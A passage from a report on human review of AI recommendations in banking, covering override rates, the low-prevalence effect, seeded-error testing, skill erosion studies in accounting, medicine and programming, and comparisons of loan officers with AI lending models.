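Reading a few files doesn't help much when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained invented statements and 3.45% left something out. A doctor reading a handful would probably see nothing wrong, but 1,000 summaries would include about 15 with invented statements and 35 with omissions. The paper also describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a document citing cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out.

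### One override rate, three explanations

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. An obvious response is to track how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Deloitte's guide *AI Workforce Transformation* tells banks to look at their last twelve months of override data. It says that if the override rate is falling steadily and reviewers' notes are sparse or formulaic, the bank may be seeing "automation bias becoming institutionalised".

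Suppose the reviewer needlessly overrides 1% of correct recommendations, and over a year her override rate falls from 2.6% to 1.8%. At least three changes could explain the fall:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | AI errors | Errors caught | Right answers changed | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 16 | about 10 | 2.6% | 4 |
| The AI improves | 10 | 8 | about 10 | 1.8% | 2 |
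| She checks less | 20 | 8 | about 10 | 1.8% | 12 |
| She makes fewer needless changes | 20 | 16 | about 2 | 1.8% | 4 |

The usual dashboard shows only the override rate, which would be the same whether the AI had improved or the reviewer was letting through six times as many errors. Rechecking her overrides wouldn't help, because the bank would find eight good ones and about ten bad ones in either case. The two cases differ only in how many errors remain in the 982 files she approved.

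Deloitte gives an invented example of a credit team whose override rate falls sharply over 18 months while the model's accuracy stays steady. Because accuracy is steady, the fall can't be due to a better AI. It could still be due to a reviewer who has stopped changing right answers, though the reopened overrides would show this, because 16 of the 18 would be good. But a bank seldom knows enough about its AI's errors to be sure that accuracy is steady.

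A drop in overrides may at first be due to chance. A monthly count that averages 26 typically varies by about five in either direction, so one month with 18 is weak evidence of a real decline.

### Why a quality sample takes years

To find errors among the approved files, the bank could have a second person redo a random 5% of all her files from scratch. That is 50 files a month, and on average only one of them contains an AI error.

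The number of AI errors needed in each period, n, to tell an earlier catch rate c₁ from a later one c₂ is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2c̄(1 − c̄)) + 0.84 √(c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂))]² / (c₁ − c₂)²

where c̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, so n is about 82. At one error a month, each period would last nearly seven years.

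Detecting a fall from 80% to 40%, as in the table, takes only about 23 errors in each period, or nearly two years. By then the bank may well have replaced the AI, the reviewer or both. Pooling ten reviewers with similar workloads would cut the time needed to collect the 82 errors to about eight months. But the result would be an average, which might not reveal that one person had stopped checking. The calculation also assumes that whoever redoes the files finds every error.

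Seeded errors shorten the wait because the bank decides how many there are. It could plant 82 in one month and another 82 a year later, but wrong recommendations would then make up about 9% of the reviewer's work in those months instead of 2%. This matters because people find more errors when errors are common. Spreading each set of 82 over three months would lower the share to just under 5%, and planting nine a month with each of ten reviewers would keep it at about 3%.

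### People miss more of what is rare

Evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes mostly from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

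*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from harmless items when targets were rare as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The shift was very large (a Hedges' g of 1.8), though smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true figure may be lower. Professional radiologists and airport screeners didn't differ significantly from novices.

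If reviewers behave in the same way, the table overstates the benefit of the improved AI. It is based on the assumption that the reviewer still catches 80% of errors after they become half as common, but she may catch a smaller share.

In the same analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may therefore overstate the problem for jobs with little feedback. An analyst who never hears about his mistakes may be less prone to this bias, though the lack of feedback makes it harder for him to notice any others.

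Of the tasks researchers have tested, identity checks come closest to banking. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people comparing pairs of photographs missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Real impostors are rarer still. *You shall not pass* includes a guess that fewer than 1% of travellers present a fake ID, so laboratory results could understate the errors in real checks.

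Mueller and colleagues then gave Londoners a facial recognition system to help them judge 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which were mismatches. The system got every pair right, and participants knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. None of them matched its score, and they had only weak insight into how well they were doing. A bank employee who checks photographs for new accounts might not be able to tell whether her checking had got worse.

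The effect also appears in simulated clerical work, where people handling email were more likely to let an attack through when attacks made up 1% of messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. But noticing a bad email or the wrong face takes only a few seconds. The search experiments didn't test checks that take reading and thought, such as working out that a summary has left out a second bank account. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks. The effect probably extends to loan files and alerts, but its size there is unknown.

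### Seeded errors as a measuring instrument

Airports have for years used planted targets to measure how often screeners catch threats. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it and then tells them it was a test. EU rules require many airports to retrain screeners with low scores.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the test images. After adjusting for the number of missed images in the sample, they estimated that 34% of test images had a badly placed threat or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

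A baggage screener who learns to recognise test images by how badly the gun has been pasted into the X-ray can score well without being any better at finding a real gun. A bank that tests its staff with fake alerts would have the same problem if, say, all the fake alerts concerned customers who had opened their accounts the week before.

Realistic seeds have a different drawback: they can raise the catch rate they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. The students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in another 50 that all contained a T. Later experiments suggested that the extra Ts helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets that looked like the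 planted ones.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a field experiment with 290 users of a platform where people compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave users feedback on them, and varied the share that showed cancerous cells. When that share was 50% rather than 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms.

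So a bank that plants wrong income figures may measure a higher catch rate than it had before it started, and perhaps only for income figures. It can still detect a change if it uses the same number and kinds of seeds in both periods. The level will be flattering, but a fall should still show. (Whether seeding also works as a remedy is a matter for the section on safeguards.)

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how to build such a test for financial work. Its reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs on companies' quarterly results. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier quarter, another company's number or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the software counted the lookups, nine of which were enough to check everything. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about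 people.

A bank could count its analysts' lookups in the same way. Unlike a catch rate, a lookup count is available for every file, so the bank could see within weeks if analysts stopped opening transactions. The count wouldn't show whether they had read what they opened, and it could also fall because analysts had learned where to look and needed fewer lookups.

### When shortcuts become normal

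A whole team can also lower its standards together, which leaves nobody to compare it with. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this happening among experts in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and managers accepted the risk. The shuttle's safe return seemed to prove them right, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them.

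Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules as they understood them, so they did not think they were doing anything wrong. She also described how the organisation's structure kept information about the risk from the people at the top.

A compliance team could do the same. The procedure tells analysts to open the transactions behind every alert. In a busy month they open only those the AI rates as high risk, nothing bad happens, and they carry on that way. A year later they open transactions only if the AI's summary looks odd. A new analyst learns this as the way to do the job, and a manager who compares her with her colleagues sees nothing unusual.

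Vaughan reconstructed one disaster in detail, so her work can't show how often such drift happens. NASA's engineers also saw the damaged seals and argued about them. The drift should be even harder to notice in an office, because an analyst who never opens the transactions won't see any problems to argue about. Nobody seems to have tracked it in teams that review AI recommendations, although one accounting firm failed to notice that its staff were losing their skills (covered in the next section).

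### Quality control that relies on agreement

Many firms have a second layer of checks, but it can miss the same errors as the first. The worst kind scores reviewers on how often they agree with the AI, because every AI error they catch then lowers their score. When the reviewer in the table checks less, her score rises from 97.4% to 98.2%.

Comparing reviewers with one another works better, but only if most of them are paying attention. Epping and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When these made up 10% of the images, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When cancerous cells were more common, the majority vote missed fewer than the average student did.

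If three reviewers each have the same catch rate c and make their mistakes independently, the majority catches an error with probability

c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors, a majority vote catches 90%. If each catches 40%, the vote catches only 35%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If the bank treats the majority's answer as correct, a reviewer in the second team who catches an error will be marked down 36% of the time, because both colleagues missed it. Reviewers who have all read the same AI summary are also likely to miss the same errors, so even an attentive team would gain less from voting than these figures suggest.

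Some firms may prefer to have an AI check the AI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on AI-written clinical notes and found that the AI judges were poor at noticing what a note had left out. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, didn't make them reliable enough to use on individual notes. The paper also cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but did about as well with omissions as with false statements. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison between doctors and AI.

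Nobody has shown that the same weakness affects quality control in banks, but the risk is easy to see. Suppose an AI's summary of an alert leaves out a second account. Another AI checks each sentence against the records and passes the summary because every sentence is true. The quality score stays high whether or not the analyst still opens the transactions. A colleague who starts from the transactions without having seen the summary has a better chance of finding the missing account.

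## Do professional skills weaken when AI does the work?

A colleague who starts from the transactions will find the missing account only if she knows how to look for one. She may have forgotten how after several years of AI summaries, or never learned if she joined the bank after it installed the AI. The bank has the same problem either way, but researchers need different evidence for each explanation. They have to know how good she used to be to show that she lost the skill, and compare her with people who learned the job without AI to show that she never acquired it.

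### An accounting firm that forgot part of its job

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of skill erosion in financial work. It studies an international accounting firm based in northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, whose accountants kept records of other companies' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over the years.

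The work is harder than it sounds, because a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. Suppose it buys a machine for €100,000. It spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years it has written off €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 for tax. An accountant has to record the €23,750 difference and track it until the two figures match.

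Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought specialised software that calculated the depreciation, produced a report laid out like the tax form and received updates whenever the law changed. The tax agency had often queried the accountants' reports but rarely did so after the switch. The firm also took some care to preserve what its staff knew, sending one accountant, the "key user", to outside training and having that person teach the others.

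In 2015 managers replaced the software with a single accounting system that handled many kinds of work but had no special functions for fixed assets. They hadn't realised how much the old software did. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the key user, who disliked the decision, soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, said "we kind of didn't even know" that the software had been recording them. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing entries and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

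The accountants regained their skills slowly. They could still open old client records in the retired software, and used them to work out how it had calculated its figures. They also read the manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the software. The firm then tried to automate the repetitive parts of the work again, but expected each team to know the work well enough to manage without its leader.

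Rinta-Kahila and colleagues went to the firm to ask about automation in general and discovered the loss of skills by accident. They held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms.

### How relying on the software led to more reliance

The researchers explain what happened with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and sometimes back to the original cause. It starts with work that is a burden. Accountants can lighten the burden by doing the work attentively until they are good at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. Both are reasonable, but the second can gradually undermine the first:

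1. The software keeps being right, so the accountants become complacent. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said there had been no danger because the software worked.
2. They lose track of what the software is doing. It could show them how it processed the data, but they rarely looked.
3. They stop keeping up with the rules. Amy often tuned out during internal training, because the software already took the rules into account.
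4. They stop assessing the output. They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, and when the agency had questions, an accountant called Mary pasted in the answers that the software suggested.
5. Their skills decline from lack of attention and practice. Doing the work by hand would now be a greater burden than before, so they depend on the software even more.

The habits that lapse in steps 2 to 4 are what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call activity awareness, competence maintenance and output assessment. While the software is running, people don't need the declining skill, so they don't notice its loss.

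The firm's managers were part of a second loop. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw no reason to insist on training. They encouraged accountants other than the key user to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and they never tested what anyone knew. That made it easier for each accountant to let the same three habits lapse.

The software's explanations may even have encouraged reliance. Accountants who know they can look up the reasoning can feel safe without ever doing so. Staff at a bank that buys an AI with an "explain" button could come to rely on it in the same way.

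The diagram is an interpretation of what people remembered. Only four of the employees interviewed had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. People who are struggling with a new system may also exaggerate how well they understood the work before the old one was introduced. The missing entries are stronger evidence, because clients and the tax agency noticed them independently. They show that the firm could no longer do the work properly, though they can't confirm each step in the diagram's loop.

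The firm lacked some knowledge because its accountants had never acquired it. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time the software arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points as thoroughly as Sue had.

This was also one firm, whose software followed fixed rules. The accountants remembered it as almost always right, so they had few errors to catch, and the harm came after it was gone. An AI that summarizes alerts makes mistakes while it is running, which might keep analysts more alert than the accountants were. But if the analysts did lose their skills, the bank would suffer every week, even with the AI still in use.

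Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite older research on software that helps auditors make decisions. That research suggests that relying heavily on it can erode the skills of even very experienced auditors, but few studies have measured how much.

### Doctors who worked with AI and without it

The best-known source of numbers from another regulated profession is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

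Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. After that, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later carried out on days without it. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

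The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still about 31% lower than before.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI was responsible, because other things changed too. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in unrecorded ways. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

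The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped by 12 points at the clinic where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two where it started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by about three points, which could easily be chance.

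Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If the AI helps as much as it did in randomised trials, where it added about eight percentage points, this result suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think instead that the trials may have overstated the benefit, because doctors who were used to AI did worse in the comparison group that worked without it. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

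The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors also had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so three months with AI are unlikely to have made them forget how to recognise a growth. It seems more likely that they were looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies when they had AI assistance.

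A Norwegian trial tested whether any harm lasts after the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across:

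| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

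The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary changes over time could have hidden an effect. Three of the less experienced doctors contributed so few examinations that the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

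Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after they started using it. That study has the same difficulty with changes over time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two co-authors have since replied to letters about that study, describing it as hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials. The evidence from medicine so far is one worrying result, which has several other possible explanations, and a better-designed trial that didn't reproduce it.

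### People who learn a task with AI

Researchers have better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place, because they can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a Python library (a set of ready-made code) none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. All 52 then took a quiz about the library without AI.

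The programmers who used AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, and on average they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and the gap appeared at every experience level.

The largest difference was in debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The typical participant ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. The gap is unfortunate because people who supervise an AI have to be good at finding errors. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, makes the same point in its summary of the trial.

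Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how participants had used the AI assistant. The four who had it write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors, were the slowest and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% and were faster than most other AI users. The groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who learned more may simply have been more interested.

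The trial measured learning over about an hour, and none of the participants had a job that depended on knowing the library. They also had no existing skill with it to lose. Shen and Tamkin write of "erosion" at one point, but they measured a failure to acquire a skill.

Firms that plan to test their staff without AI may have trouble keeping them from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Clearer warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so the researchers switched to a platform that let them record screens.

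*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on a simpler skill. In one, 585 people from an online panel worked through 11 fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then three more without it. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version found a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it had screened out more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

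Most of the chatbot users said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. They also earned the same whether or not they got the answers right, so they lost no money by giving up. Adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the lower scores may reflect a lack of recent practice. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, and many of the chatbot users hadn't.

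Liu and colleagues also summarise two studies of students. Bastani and colleagues found that school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, though a version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm. Barcaui found lasting harm among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

Research on consultants comes closer to the work of a junior analyst. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The improvement didn't last after they lost access to the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton. A junior analyst could be in the same position without her manager knowing. Her reports would look competent from her first week, and the manager would have no earlier, unaided work to compare them with.

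These experiments are short, and few involve professionals doing their own jobs, so they can't show how much a trainee would fail to learn over two years in a compliance team. But their results consistently show that people learn less when they get AI to do the work, and some suggest that people who use AI to understand the work may lose little of that learning.

### Which skills can a firm afford to lose?

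People have long given up skills that machines made unnecessary. Few drivers of automatic cars regret that they can't change gear by hand, and a loan officer who can no longer work out compound interest on paper can probably spend her time better on other work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that firms have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and that people who keep practising them may have less time to learn new ones.

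Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to colonoscopy in a letter about the Polish study. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can put less effort into watching for them and more into examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots. They think the reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or giving misleading results. They therefore recommend regular practice without the AI, which the section on safeguards covers.

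Even the accounting firm's experience partly supports letting skills go. The software worked for seven years and freed the accountants for other work. Sue could fairly say that the danger came from managers who removed it without finding out what it did. If they had kept it, the lost skills might not have mattered for years. But the firm would still have depended on a supplier that understood the firm's work better than the firm did, and the supplier could have used this to charge more.

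The argument for letting a skill go fails if workers still have to judge the output or take over when the system stops. The accountants had to do both, because they were legally responsible for reports they no longer examined and had to produce the reports themselves when the software was no longer available. Similarly, a bank's analysts would have to handle incoming alerts themselves if a supplier withdrew its AI at short notice.

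Taking over from the software and judging its reports call for somewhat different skills. To take over, the accountants needed to be able to do the whole job. To judge the reports, they needed to know that the difference between the accounting and tax figures had to appear somewhere, but they didn't need to be quick at calculating depreciation. Similarly, a loan officer who has forgotten how to calculate a debt ratio can still be a good reviewer if she can tell when a ratio makes no sense for a bakery.

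It is less clear whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. The programmers who asked only about concepts did fairly well on the quiz, but they had also written the code and fixed their own mistakes. An analyst who has only read AI summaries may not know what a summary could have left out.

A bank might decide that analysts no longer need to know how to trace money from one account to another. It would then have to stop counting their signatures as a check on the AI's summaries, and find someone else who could take over if the AI stopped working.

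## Does human review improve lending and investment decisions?

Human review is worth having only if it improves decisions. This is easiest to test in lending, because a loan eventually makes or loses money and researchers can compare the loan officer's decision with the AI's recommendation. Officers have tended to do well when they learned something that wasn't in the file, and badly when the file was complicated or their own incentives favored the wrong decision.

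### Machines against people

In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2014), a researcher argued that lending was one area where people could still beat machines. The loan officers in that research added value to an automated model that used more than 700 pieces of data about each borrower.

In more recent comparisons, models have done better than people. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), Liu studied a Chinese lender to small businesses whose officers mainly decided how much to lend, and found that a machine learning model did better than the officers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discuss Liu's work in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. They say that the officers used fewer of the facts in the file and combined them in simpler ways. The officers also relied heavily on whatever stood out, a weakness Dawes had described in other experts.

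Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, report a cleaner test. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to it or to a human underwriter. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The system's loans carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default.

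Some of that gap came from the underwriters' incentive to win business rather than from a difference in intelligence. The company restricted loans of more than 125% of the car's value for risky borrowers. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and they could win these borrowers by offering a loan just under the limit at an attractive rate. On loans just below 125%, the machine's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters', and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower.

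Loan complexity explains more of the gap between people and the machine. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that they did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and harder to assess.

These underwriters decided without seeing the machine's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have reviewed it. The lender also acquired its loans through dealers, which probably gave its staff less chance to learn things about borrowers that the machine didn't have in its data.

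### A lender that brought its officers back

The company that Chen and colleagues studied lends to small businesses in China. Its officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model then made them all until mid-2023. By that time regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to justify lending to them. The company also wanted a broader range of customers, for whom soft information was likely to matter more. It hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say.

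The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. She meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, then decides and writes down her reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. On average, they also lent more than it recommended (162,000 yuan against 127,000), at a lower rate (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17).

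The 61% leaves out applicants whom the officers refused, because Chinese privacy rules don't allow the company to keep their records. It therefore isn't an override rate, and nobody can calculate how often officers agreed when the AI recommended a refusal.

Each loan is a credit line, which the customer draws on as needed. Chen and colleagues measured an officer's contribution as

contribution (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount the customer drew

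Loan officers improved on the AI's terms by a mean of 0.21% and a median of 0.18%, or about 200 yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed, before the cost of their salaries. They did better than the AI's terms on 57% of loans and worse on 43%. The standard deviation was 6.2%, about 30 times the mean, so individual decisions often gained or lost far more than the average.

The officers' extra profit came from lending more. Average profit was about 9% higher on their terms than on the AI's, but their credit lines were 27% larger, so they earned less per yuan of credit. That suits a company with money to spare, but one short of funds might do better to use the AI's terms and find more customers.

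### Estimating what the AI would have earned

The company lent on the officers' terms, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit it would have made on the AI's terms. Their own worked example shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

The AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that a customer with half the limit would have drawn half as much, so they estimate that the company would have made 3,491 yuan on a 50,000 yuan loan under the AI's recommendation. They therefore credit the officer with an extra 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the actual loan.

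But the AI's limit would have covered everything this customer drew. If he had drawn the full 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the company would have made 6,982 yuan (twice 3,491), and the officer's decision would have cost the company 1,049 yuan.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that customers with larger limits borrow more, by about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of credit. But this compares different customers, and an officer may set a high limit because the customer has told her he needs the money. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the same customer would have borrowed with a lower limit.

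They also assume that each customer would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. This matters less because the company rarely lost the money it lent. It pursues debtors hard, and may contact their relatives and business associates to shame the debtors into paying. The results were similar when Chen and colleagues left out loans that had defaulted. But an AI's caution has little benefit when nearly everyone repays, so the same comparison might favour the AI more in a recession.

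The hardest assumption concerns the 61% of loans that the AI would have refused. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the average rate on loans approved the month before. This lowers the AI's average interest rate in the comparison from the 18.2% it recommended to 16.4%. Most of their findings about when officers helped or hurt still held when they used the AI's own rates instead.

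The estimate reasonably assumes that the company would have lent the money elsewhere, but it uses the previous month's average rate, which the officers set lower than the AI recommends. A company that followed its AI would presumably charge other customers the AI's rates too, which would raise its estimated profit. However, some customers might have refused to pay 18% and gone to a competitor, in which case the AI's terms would have earned nothing from them. The average contribution is too small, and depends too much on assumptions like these, to settle whether the officers were worth having.

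### When the officers helped and when they hurt

The differences between loans are more informative than the average, because an error in the method affects them only if its size varies by type of loan. Chen and colleagues looked for soft information in the officers' written reasons, and for signs of divided loyalty, overconfidence and tiredness.

The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered an officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, with the other features held constant. The last column gives the same estimates, assuming customers would have drawn the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it. Results in brackets were not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

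| Feature of the loan | Main estimate | If borrowing had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.29 | (+0.17) |
| Comments discuss business prospects | (+0.18) | (+0.10) |
| Family would support the borrower | +0.36 | (+0.13) |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.17 | −0.89 |
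| Application from a remote area | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | (−0.20) | (−0.12) |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.24 | (−0.10) |
| Working hours next to a holiday | −0.34 | (−0.02) |

Officers helped most when they learned things a database is unlikely to contain. One noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating his homestead and that the work was now finished. Another wrote that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments.

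The harm was larger than the help, and the evidence for it depends less on the assumption about borrowing. A shared home province did about three times as much harm as the best soft information did good. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues also made worse decisions, and the company encouraged the rivalry by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large meeting-room screen. Applications from remote areas did badly too, probably because officers seldom travelled there to check on the staff who had prepared them.

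Officers did worst with borrowers who already had loans from other institutions. Chen and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, arguing that officers should have known the AI was better at complicated cases and left its terms alone. Officers could equally have found these cases hard, as the American underwriters did. They may also have cut their rates to compete with the borrowers' other lenders.

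Chen and colleagues also count it as algorithm aversion when an officer asks to see a document the AI has already processed, though many banks would call that checking. The result for these requests was not significant once they controlled for the other features, so it is weak evidence that rereading the accounts does harm.

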